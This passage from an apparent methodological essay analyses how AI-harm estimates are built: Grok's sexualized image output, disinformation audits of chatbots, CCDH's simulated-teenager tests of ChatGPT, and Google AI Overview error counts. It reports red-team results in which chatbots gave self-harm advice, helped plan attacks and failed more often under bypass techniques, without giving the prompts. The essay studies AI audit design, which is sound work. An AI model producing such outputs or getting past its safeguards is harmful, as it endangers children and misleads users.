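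| New York Times | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | 525,000 of 4.4 million, all from Jan 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | Two AI models; people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images |
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | 20,000, not exhaustive | People in minimal attire | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; 100 images checked by hand | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, Jan 5 to 6 | Images posted by the Grok account | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Oh's own analysis | 6,700 images an hour |

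Most of the gap between the estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million comes from whom the researchers counted. The Times counted only women. According to an article carried by Newswav, almost 2 million of the images in the Center's estimate showed women, or about 43% of all the images Grok posted. Bouchaud reports that 53% of images showed minimal attire and that 81% of those showed women, which also gives 43%. So in all three analyses, sexualized or scantily dressed women appear in 41% to 43% of Grok's images, even though the analyses used different models and definitions.

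That leaves about a million images in the Center's total, presumably mostly of men. The Center's two extra days account for perhaps another 100,000 images of women. The Times's cautious classification could explain the rest, since an image counted only if it passed both of the Times's models. If each model caught 95% of the images it should have, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 90% would have passed both.

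The close agreement on women is partly luck. Bouchaud's period ended just as the surge was starting, and "minimal attire" leaves out sexual poses in ordinary clothes. The manual checks were also too small to rule out sizable errors. Bouchaud's check of 100 images, for instance, has a margin of about 10 percentage points. (Bouchaud's figures also don't quite fit together. The report finds a person in 94% of images and minimal attire in 55% of those, which gives 52%, not 53%.)

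The Times's total also depends on December 31 and January 8 resembling the week between them. If activity was steady, those two days accounted for about a million of the 4.4 million images. If their share of sexualized images differed from the other days' share by ten percentage points, the total would change by about 100,000, far more than the sampling error of 6,000.

Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Oh's rate of 6,700 an hour is about 161,000 a day. TechSpot reports that Oh also found 85% of Grok's images to be sexualized. If both figures describe the same data, Oh saw about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times's count averages about 20,000 an hour. Oh may have collected only part of the account's output, which would make the hourly figure too low even if the 85% were too high. The hourly figure should not be extrapolated over 11 days, because the result, about 1.8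 million, would match the Times's total only by coincidence.

The same story compares Oh's 6,700 with an average of 79 "undressing" images an hour on each of the five other leading sites. Grok's count includes images that are merely suggestive, so the ratio of 85 to 1 may exaggerate the difference. Even if only a tenth of Grok's images were "undressing" images, Grok would have produced more than eight times as many of them as the average site.

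### Two percent, half a percent and 30 images

The figures for children are easier to misread because Bouchaud's includes every image of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, even in ordinary clothes. Such images made up 2% of the sample, four times the Center's 0.5%. Bouchaud reviewed these roughly 400 images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample.

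| | Share of all images | Applied to 4.6 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Appears 18 or younger (AI Forensics) | 2% | 92,000 |
| Sexualized and likely a child (the Center) | 0.5% | 23,338 |
| Young woman or girl in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | 0.15% | 6,900 |

Calling the 2% "sexualized images of children" would overstate the Center's total by a factor of four. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later policy brief, adds a footnote to prevent this mistake, saying the people were not necessarily in minimal attire.

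Sampling error can't explain the difference between Bouchaud's 0.15% and the Center's 0.5%. The exact confidence interval for Bouchaud's 30 in 20,000 is 0.10% to 0.21%, and the Center's is 0.41% to 0.61%. The Center used a broader definition that included boys and sexual situations as well as clothing. Its sample also came mostly from January, when requests had surged, so applying Bouchaud's late-December rate to the Center's 4.6 million images would not give a sound total.

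### Nobody measured consent

The Center did not look at the prompts, as Engadget points out, so its estimate does not separate edited photographs of real people from images Grok invented from a text description. It also cannot show whether a real person had agreed to the edit. A picture of a user in a swimsuit, made at that user's own request, would count, and so would a picture of an invented person on a beach.

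Several summaries omit this distinction. The incident entry in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which is labeled as AI-generated, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. heise online's *Analyses* calls them all deepfakes.

Many of the people depicted probably had not consented. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person asking was not the author of the original post. But these mentions included ordinary questions as well as image requests, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photograph, so we can't conclude that 97.5% of the 3 million images were made without consent. An auditor could get a better estimate by drawing a few hundred sexualized images at random and reading the conversation around each one. With 400 images, the margin of error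 would be about 5 percentage points, or 150,000 of the 3 million. Some cases would remain unclear, and the auditor should report these separately.

### One every 41 seconds

The Center's estimate also gave rise to two averages, 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. Eleven days contain 15,840 minutes, or 950,400 seconds:

3,002,712 / 15,840 = 190 images a minute

950,400 / 23,338 = 41 seconds per image

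These averages add no information and hide the totals' uncertainty. The interval of 19,000 to 28,300 images of children corresponds to one image every 34 to 50 seconds.

They also suggest a steady pace, but output varied greatly. A caption in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* puts the peak at nearly 600,000 images a day. The difference between the Center's and the Times's population counts implies only about 110,000 a day on December 29 and 30. If the shares of images that were sexualized and that sexualized children had stayed constant, Grok would have posted about 50 sexualized images a minute on those first days and 270 at the peak. Sexualized images of children would have appeared every two and a half minutes at first and every 29 seconds at the peak.

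The averages also cannot show how many people were affected. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each, and users could edit the same photograph repeatedly, so three million images might depict far fewer than three million people.

### The companies' replies

X and xAI did not comment for the Times's article, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment on the Center's findings. After Oh's analysis, an X spokesperson said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement. Musk denied knowing of any naked underage images made by Grok. His denial doesn't contradict the Center's figure, which includes images of children in underwear or swimwear.

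None of these replies challenged the sampling or offered a different total. Engadget raised the main methodological caution in the coverage, noting that the Center had relied on an AI tool to classify the images. X could test the estimates better than anyone because it had the posts, including deleted ones if it kept copies, and the requests that led to them.

### From estimates to lawsuits

Regulators began investigating before the Center and the Times published their estimates on January 22. According to AI Forensics' timeline, French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, Britain's Ofcom on January 12 and California on January 14.

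The figures then spread quickly. British members of Parliament wrote to the technology secretary on February 3, citing the estimates of 3 million images and 190 a minute (TheyWorkForYou, 2026). They also wrote that the research "found" 23,000 images that appeared to depict children, when it had found 101 and estimated the rest. In the United States, the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* announced a joint demand by 35 attorneys general and referred to "tens of thousands" of images, fewer than Oh's figure for a single day.

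A class action filed on January 23, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), cites both the Times's and the Center's estimates. It also alleges that requests "did not slow down" after X limited the image tools to paying users, and supports this with an estimate of 1,500 deepfakes an hour on January 9. That would be a fall of almost 80% from Oh's estimate of 6,700 an hour a few days earlier, though the two estimates may not have counted the same things. A count of images is also a poor guide to the size of the class, which is made up of people.

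Baltimore's March complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), presents the 3,000,000 and 23,000 figures as estimates and names the Center as their source. The city seeks a civil penalty for each violation of its consumer protection ordinance, but the Center's total covers Grok's public posts worldwide and doesn't measure how many of them Baltimore residents saw.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualized images made with AI. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both suits rely heavily on investigative journalism about Grok. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" misused the tool.

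Virginia is asking for $2,500 per willful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial. The state accuses the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards, so an image isn't automatically a violation, and multiplying $2,500 by 3 million images to get $7.5 billion may not give the right penalty. The court would have to decide what counts as one violation and then count how many took place in Virginia. The companies' own records of users, posts and views would be much more useful for that than a larger sample of images.

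## How the choice of prompts changes the rate

Outsiders could sample Grok's images because the account posted them publicly. With a private chatbot, most auditors have to write their own prompts and count the harmful answers. The test rate is an average over the prompts they chose, so another set of prompts can give a very different rate for the same model.

### The same model at 30% and 0.1%

Suppose real prompts fall into several types. If s_k is the share of real use that belongs to type k, and f_k is the model's failure rate on that type, then:

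deployment rate = Σ s_k × f_k

An audit calculates the same sum with the auditor's shares in place of the real ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of prompt | Share of real use | Failure rate | Contribution to deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, such as recipes and homework | 97% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| Direct questions on a sensitive topic | 2.8% | 1% | 0.028% |
| Hard prompts, such as those disguised as fiction | 0.2% | 30% | 0.060% |
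| All prompts | 100% | | 0.098% |

An auditor who uses only hard prompts reports a rate of 30%, and one who mixes hard and direct prompts equally reports 15.5%. The rate in real use is about 0.1%. Testing more hard prompts would make the 30% estimate more precise, but the auditor still would not learn that such prompts make up 0.2% of use. If they made up 2%, the rate in real use would be about 0.6%.

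Hard prompts are still worth testing, because they cause about 60% of the failures in this example. But the auditor's hard prompts may also be harder than the users'. An auditor who spends a week refining the wording will probably get a higher failure rate than a user who tries once.

### Russian disinformation at 33% and 5%

*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (NewsGuard, March 2025) reported that ten major chatbots repeated false claims in 33.55% of their answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, wrote three prompts for each of 15 claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Kremlin propaganda. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true, and a "malign" one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation.

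*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure, with 21 of 416 answers (5%) supporting a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45, on 15 claims | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure ones |
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 |
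| Date | Published in March 2025 | Tested on April 22, 2025 |
| What counted | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers per prompt from each chatbot | 1 | 8 (4 in Manchester, 4 in Bern) |
| Result | 151 of 450 | 21 of 416 |

Alyukov and colleagues' study differed from NewsGuard's in nearly every respect, so it was not a strict replication. The difference in prompts probably mattered most. One of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned the platform. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, which makes it easier to reject the claim. They also used no malign prompts.

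NewsGuard did not report results for each style of prompt. If every chatbot had failed on every malign prompt and almost never on the others, the total would still have been about 33%. NewsGuard's published examples rule out that extreme case, but they don't give a rate for innocent questions.

The difference in coding explains less. Of 570 answers in a 2024 audit, NewsGuard counted 152 that repeated a false claim outright and 29 that repeated one with a caveat. Leaving out the 29 would have lowered the rate from 31.75% to 26.7%. A similar adjustment would lower the 33% to about 28%.

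The choice of chatbots could matter more. All four that Alyukov and colleagues tested came from brands in NewsGuard's ten, but NewsGuard withheld individual scores. If those four had failed 5% of the time in its audit, the other six would have had to fail 53% of the time to produce its overall rate. Chatbots do differ: Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers in the later study. The later date may also have lowered the failure rate, because a chatbot searching the web in April could find debunks that weren't there earlier, including NewsGuard's own report.

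### What clustering does to the 5%

The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts. If the answers were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 3.2% to 7.6%, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated runs of Gemini disagreed on 17% of prompts on average. Independent answers with Gemini's failure rate of 13.5% would disagree 23% of the time. The difference implies an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.27.

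If that correlation applied to all 32 answers to each prompt, the design effect would make the 416 answers about as informative as 44 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.5–16%. The same adjustment, applied to the 30 answers for each of NewsGuard's claims, widens its interval from 29–38% to about 22–47%. Both adjusted intervals are rough, because the correlation comes from one chatbot and the prompts weren't randomly sampled. The intervals still don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

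The two audits' results are closer when measured by how often answers linked to Pravda. NewsGuard found direct links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 of 416 (8%). In the later study, the links depended almost entirely on the prompt.

| Prompts in the later study | Answers with Pravda links | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 0 of 96 | 0% |
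| Adapted from NewsGuard | 14 of 160 | 9% |
| Obscure claims | 20 of 160 | 12.5% |

Copilot linked to Pravda sites in all eight answers to each of three questions, in four of eight answers to another, and in none of its answers to the other nine. Asking the same 13 questions another hundred times would reveal little about how Copilot answers other questions.

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that "data voids," topics with little reliable coverage, explained the links better than deliberate manipulation of the chatbots. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi partly agrees, writing in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that chatbots are generally reliable on heavily covered events and less reliable where credible coverage is thin. Every chatbot except DeepSeek debunked the Kremlin's denials about the massacre in Bucha. An auditor could therefore get a rate near zero by choosing 15 famous events, or a high one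 by choosing 15 obscure rumors.

Neither audit measured how often ordinary users receive disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues think users rarely encounter it, because someone has to ask a specific question about a poorly covered topic and the safeguards have to fail. That is plausible, but their 5% rate also comes from tests. They call on companies to release aggregated data on real use.

### NewsGuard's reply and its later audits

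Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, which is a fair complaint. They also objected that it used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, but this applies to at most the malign third of the prompts. Their complaint that NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as if they had repeated it overstates the problem, because its rules counted an answer as a debunk if it identified the claim as misinformation.

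NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* answers such criticism without naming the study. It calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug," because real users include propagandists and people with agendas. It also says the company has given researchers fresh claims and prompts on request.

Real users may well write all three kinds of prompt, but not necessarily equally often. Suppose chatbots fail on 20% of innocent prompts, 35% of leading ones and 45% of malign ones, an average of 33% with equal weighting. If 90% of real questions about these claims are innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign, the failure rate on those questions is about 22%. The rate across all chatbot use would be far lower, since most questions are about something else.

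NewsGuard also says that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that replications weeks later will differ because reliable reporting accumulates and companies update their systems. This defense fits its monthly audits better than the March audit, which tested claims dating from April 2022 to February 2025.

The results of later audits varied widely. NewsGuard reported rates on general news topics of more than a third in August 2025 and more than 28% in January 2026. It also found that Claude repeated 15% of pro-Kremlin falsehoods when asked in the voice of typical users, and that Mistral's chatbot repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time. The claims changed from one audit to the next, so these figures don't show a trend.

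In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), the top ten chatbots repeated Russian claims in 20% of answers to 30 prompts. A model supplied with NewsGuard's data repeated none. The system gave that model NewsGuard's own debunk whenever a prompt matched a claim in its database, so the zero is unsurprising. NewsGuard licenses this data to technology companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need it. The 20% could still be right, but that interest is a good reason for someone else to check the prompts.

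NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of six chatbots, conducted with an outside partner. The test used a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted a debunk only if the answer opened correctly, analyzed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion.

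Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That would be a strong objection to an estimate of how often users see propaganda, but it is weaker against NPR's main comparison, in which chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did. The comparison used the same questions for both, so the difference is informative even if few people ask them.

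### Simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which made the estimate of 3 million Grok images, also tested how ChatGPT responds to children in danger. Its report *Fake Friend* (2025) reported that ChatGPT gave instructions for self-harm, suicide planning and disordered eating within minutes, and sometimes wrote goodbye letters.

For CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one asking about self-harm and suicide, one about eating disorders and one about drugs and alcohol. Each persona used 20 prompts in conversations of up to two hours. The researchers then repeated each test 20 times through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful, or 638 responses according to Education Week (2025).

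If the 1,200 responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But they came from only 60 prompts, and at an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5 the margin would be about 9 points. Some of the prompts also included pretexts, and FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports that some harmful answers came after the researchers claimed to be asking for a school project or a friend.

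OpenAI told the Associated Press in August 2025 that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations. It did not directly address the findings.

CCDH published a new test in November 2026, after OpenAI had promised parental notifications and stronger safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% with simple bypass techniques. ChatGPT almost never notified the parents when a child appeared to be in crisis. The article gives no sample size, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, and it includes no reply from OpenAI.

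The fall from 53% to 41% may reflect better safeguards, but it could also come from different prompts. The 2025 rate included at least some answers obtained with pretexts, while the 2026 report gave a separate rate for bypasses. If the 2026 test had mixed plain and bypass prompts equally, the rate would have been about 62%, and safeguards would have seemed to get worse.

These tests are good evidence that the safeguards are unreliable. If a company promises that its chatbot will not write a suicide note for a child, one note disproves it, and repeated failures show that the first was not a fluke. The notification result is especially informative because the feature exists for exactly the situation CCDH simulated. CCDH's standard is that safeguards should not "fail even once," and a test can show that a product misses that standard without estimating how often teenagers encounter harm.

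The tests can't show that 41% of teenagers' conversations, or even 41% of their conversations about self-harm, produce dangerous advice. To estimate either rate, an auditor would need a sample of teenagers' real conversations that reflects how often they use a pretext or continue after a refusal.

A shared set of prompts can also show which products are worse. In March 2026, CCDH and CNN published a test of ten chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, eight of the ten helped plan violent attacks, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so in nearly every interaction. Those two had weaker protections against these requests than the other chatbots, even if users rarely make such requests.

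### Why the same prompts can give different answers

An auditor who reuses another team's prompts may still get a different rate, because companies can change a product without announcing it, sometimes in response to the audit. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those queries. Google said it had already updated some of its responses.

Two models with similar names may also behave differently. In a small side test in Britain, Alyukov and colleagues found that 6% of ChatGPT-4o's answers supported disinformation, compared with none of ChatGPT-4o-mini's. The rate was 10% for Grok-3 and zero for Grok-2. In each pair, one model failed three times and the other never did. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so these results are only suggestive.

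Whether researchers test a model through its web version or its API also matters. Alyukov and colleagues used the web versions with default settings because ordinary users do. They couldn't confirm the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because companies may use different defaults in their apps and APIs. CCDH's large test in 2025 used the API, which doesn't apply a ChatGPT account's age settings, so its 53% figure doesn't reflect protections that apply only to teenagers' accounts.

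In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, location had little visible effect on how often chatbots supported false claims, with about 10 supporting answers in Manchester and 11 in Bern. But the chatbots cited Russian state-controlled sources less often in Manchester. NewsGuard lists subscription tier, language and earlier conversations as further influences. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. A test that stops at the first reply may therefore give a higher failure rate than a longer conversation would.

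Finally, a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary at random. In the most extreme comparison, two runs of Gemini gave different results on 5 of the 13 prompts (38%). Two auditors who each asked every question once could easily get different results for Gemini, even on the same day.

### A replication that separates the causes

To find out why two audits disagree, a replication should start with the original answers and change one thing at a time. The next table uses invented rates to show how these changes could account for a fall from 33% to 5%.

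| Step | Rate | Change due to |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, original coding rules | 33% | |
| Original answers, new coding rules | 28% | Coding |
| Same prompts and chatbots, tested again now | 20% | Time and random variation |
| Only the chatbots in the new audit | 14% | Choice of chatbots |
| New prompts | 5% | Choice of prompts |

The people who label the answers should not know which audit each one came from. The team should also try more than one order of the steps, because the order can affect the result. For example, new coding rules might matter less for the new prompts than for the old ones.

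A second experiment can separate the technical causes. The team could run 60 prompts on the same day through the chat interface and the API, from two locations, with new accounts and accounts with a history. For the API, the team would have to supply the history as earlier messages. With five repetitions of each of the eight combinations, this takes 2,400 answers per chatbot. Comparing answers to the same prompt across conditions shows the effect of each condition, and the repetitions show how much variation is random.

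Adding prompts is better than adding repetitions. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.27, 60 prompts with five answers each are about as informative as 144 independent answers, while 15 prompts with 20 answers each are only about as informative as 49.

The team should repeat the test on later dates to detect unannounced updates, and include a fixed version of the model through the API if the company offers one. If the chatbot's rate changes while the fixed version's stays the same, the company has probably changed the chatbot, or the web pages it searches have changed. Running some prompts with web search turned off helps distinguish these explanations. The team should also keep half of its prompts private until the last round. If the chatbot improves only on the published half, the company may have corrected its answers to those prompts without making it safer in general.

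### Attempts that nobody reports

A test rate also depends on which attempts the auditor counts. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts, each with a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, and keeps only the 50 or so that produce one. The failure rate is 100% if the team reports those first answers, but about 5% if it collects new answers to the same prompts. In practice, some prompts are more likely to produce harmful answers than others, so the new rate would usually fall between 5% and 100%, but readers can't judge it without knowing about the 950 or so discarded prompts.

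This problem arose in the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. The publishers produced about 4,659 records from their investigation of Claude and withheld the rest. They said the records they produced were all the prompts and outputs they had relied on. If all 4,659 contained lyrics and the investigators had made 5,000 attempts, the success rate would have been 93%. With 500,000 attempts, it would have been less than 1%.

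Anthropic asked for the undisclosed prompts, outputs and settings so it could rebut the allegation that Claude readily reproduced lyrics on a massive scale. It said the allegation would fail if the successes had required "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts." The publishers replied that the material was attorney work product, which US law generally protects because it can reveal how lawyers are preparing a case.

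In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the publishers for the time being. It agreed that prompts written for a legal investigation can be protected because they can reveal lawyers' thinking. The publishers had given up part of that protection by relying on some prompts, but the court found Anthropic's request for every prompt, setting and date too broad. The publishers had cited their results only as examples of infringement, and it was not yet clear how they would try to prove massive use. The court therefore left Anthropic free to ask for more specific facts later.

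By October it was clearer that the publishers intended to argue that Claude's guardrails had failed in the publishers' tests. The court therefore ruled on October 12 that Anthropic must be able to find out how often the guardrails "did not fail." It ordered the publishers to disclose high-level figures about their investigation. For the random sample of 5 million records, they had to report how many of their attempts had succeeded and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise produced no lyrics.

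This was a sensible compromise because the totals show how many attempts failed without revealing the prompts. The random sample could also include attempts the publishers had never disclosed. If 50 of 200 sampled publisher records had lyrics, the success rate would be about 25%, with an exact interval of 19% to 32%. That would still be a test rate, since it depends on how skillfully the investigators wrote their prompts.

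Concord Music Group and Anthropic then disagreed about the separate set of 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by keyword search, and they set out their positions in a joint statement on October 31. Anthropic wanted the same counts for this set, calling them the "denominator" for any positive results the publishers might use. The publishers said that the order covered only the random sample and that they would not rely on their own prompts in the keyword set.

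Even with those counts, the denominator could have been incomplete. The search looked for song titles and lyrics, so it could easily have missed failed attempts that contained neither.

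## Unknown denominators

A court could make the music publishers count their failed attempts. Watchdogs and journalists rarely have that power over a company, so they often lack a reliable total number of outputs, which they need to estimate how many outputs are harmful from a known rate, or to calculate the rate from a count of harmful cases.

Some companies don't publish their total traffic, and outsiders can't count private conversations the way they counted Grok's public images. Others publish a total but not the share that resembles the auditor's test prompts. When people report harmful cases to a database or post them online, there is usually no record of how many others used the same system without trouble.

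### From 91% correct to 51 million errors an hour

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini models, above the results of some searches. In April 2026 the New York Times published a test of their accuracy that it had commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated copy of the article, the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model. The article's estimate of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour is based on the 91% and Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year.

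These errors are neither rare nor always harmful. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it opened in 1986. But the estimate is an unusually clear example of a total that depends on an unknown denominator. The simplest version of the arithmetic is:

5 trillion searches × 9% = 450 billion errors a year

450 billion / 8,760 hours = 51 million errors an hour, or about 860,000 a minute

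This estimate assumes that every search shows an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do, and got 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour. Both results fit the phrase "tens of millions," although one is twice the other.

Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that the 91% accuracy rate comes from only 1,609 overviews. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.4 percentage points, compared with less than one point for 4,326 answers. If every search shows an overview, this means 43 to 59 million errors an hour. Oumi left out overviews whose citations it couldn't trace to exact passages on the cited pages, and these may have been more or less accurate than the rest.

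### How many searches show an overview

Oumi's test could not measure how often overviews appear, because its program repeated a search several times if the first attempt produced none. Other sources have measured this. Pew Research Center used browsing data from a panel of US adults. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran trending searches through an automated browser. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) collected figures from two firms that track search results, Similarweb and Semrush. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used a fixed list of queries.

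| Source | Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 US trending queries, March to April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Panel members' searches, March 2025 | 18% |
| Similarweb | Tracked queries, July 2026 | 43% |
| Semrush | Tracked queries, July 2026 | 48% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure* | 499 English queries | 97.0% |

The highest share is seven times the lowest. Some of that difference is due to growth, since the trackers' figures were about 13% to 20% a year earlier. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. In Pew's data, the share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten or more. Xu's figure also isn't quite a share of searches, because each trending query counts equally, however many people typed it.

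The phrasing of queries also matters for the error rate. Questions made up 8% of Xu's queries but produced 36% of the overviews. The other 64% appeared for queries that weren't phrased as questions, and SimpleQA provides little evidence about the accuracy of those overviews because it consists of questions. Even if Oumi's 9% error rate were exactly right for real questions, it would apply to only about a third of the overviews in Xu's sample.

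### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes." It said SimpleQA contained wrong answers and didn't reflect what people search for. Google later also objected to using one AI to grade another, in a statement to Ortiz reported in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3% were faulty. If each of these had made a correct overview look wrong, the real error rate would be about 6% and the total would fall by a third.

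The problem may be somewhat bigger than that. *SimpleQA Verified*, by Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), presents a cleaner version of the benchmark. At one stage, the researchers removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) for being ambiguous or having conflicting sources. They had already favored questions that several models got wrong, which are more likely to have a faulty answer key.

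Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points on the two versions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing some of the easier questions offset much of the effect of the corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues resolved conflicting sources and allowed reasonable ranges for numerical answers. It then fell to 55.6%, close to the original 55.1%, when they removed those easier questions.

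The objection to AI grading is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded each overview against a reference answer, which is much easier than judging whether a response is harmful. When Wei and colleagues read 300 grades from a similar automated grader, they disagreed with two. Oumi should still have published GPT-5's error rate on the overviews. Webb gives error rates only for HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, which checked whether the cited pages supported each claim. If GPT-5 wrongly failed 2% of correct overviews, the overviews' real error rate would be about 7%.

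Google's best objection is that the questions are unlike real searches. SimpleQA includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The questions also cover obscure facts, and 119 of them are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid."

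It's not clear which way the difference biases the result. Questions chosen to defeat a chatbot's memory may be easy for a system that can look up the answer. But real searches include breaking news. One man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died got an overview denying the death, shown above a news article about it.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial check with more natural queries. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and didn't mention another 7.0%. Some of these were false alarms, such as weather figures that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. Neither percentage can replace Oumi's 9%, because a claim can be true without support from the cited page, and an overview contains about 13 claims on average. If no overview had more than one contradicted claim, 35% of overviews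 would have one. Oumi checked only whether an overview answered the question correctly and ignored any other errors in it.

Google could settle much of this by fact-checking a random sample of real overviews. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, points out in Ortiz's article that the company has not published independently verified accuracy data. The only figure from Google in the Times article was a 28% error rate for Gemini 3 without search, which is a different system from the one that produces the overviews.

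### Giving a total without knowing the traffic

The safest option is to report only the conditional rate, which describes test results and requires no traffic figures. In February 2026, about 9% of the overviews that Oumi could grade gave a wrong answer to a SimpleQA question.

An auditor who wants to convey scale can give the total as a function of whatever is unknown. If *s* is the share of searches that show an overview and *e* is the share of those overviews that are wrong, then Google's 5 trillion searches a year imply:

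errors per hour = 571 million × *s* × *e*

A table of scenarios shows how much the estimate depends on each unknown. The error rates below are one third of Oumi's February figure, the full February figure, and Oumi's October figure.

| Share of searches with an overview | 3% wrong | 9% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 2.3 million an hour | 7.0 million | 12 million |
| 43% | 7.4 million | 22 million | 37 million |
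| 100% | 17 million | 51 million | 86 million |

The Times's estimate of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour is plausible if close to half of searches show an overview and the 9% error rate carries over to real searches. With Xu's figure for the share of searches that show an overview and a 3% error rate, the total would be about 2 million an hour. That is still a lot of wrong answers, so the Times could have made its point with a lower, safer number.

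Published usage figures can also set bounds. Google's chief executive said in July 2025 that overviews had passed 2 billion monthly users. If each user saw at least one overview a month, Google showed at least 24 billion a year. At an error rate of 9%, that is about 250,000 errors an hour. If every search showed an overview, there would be 51 million errors an hour. The upper figure is 200 times the lower one, so these bounds are of little use for Google. Such bounds are more useful when a company publishes a figure closer to the number of outputs. Even a wide range can be enough to show whether a harm affects dozens of people or millions.

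### Combining the uncertainties

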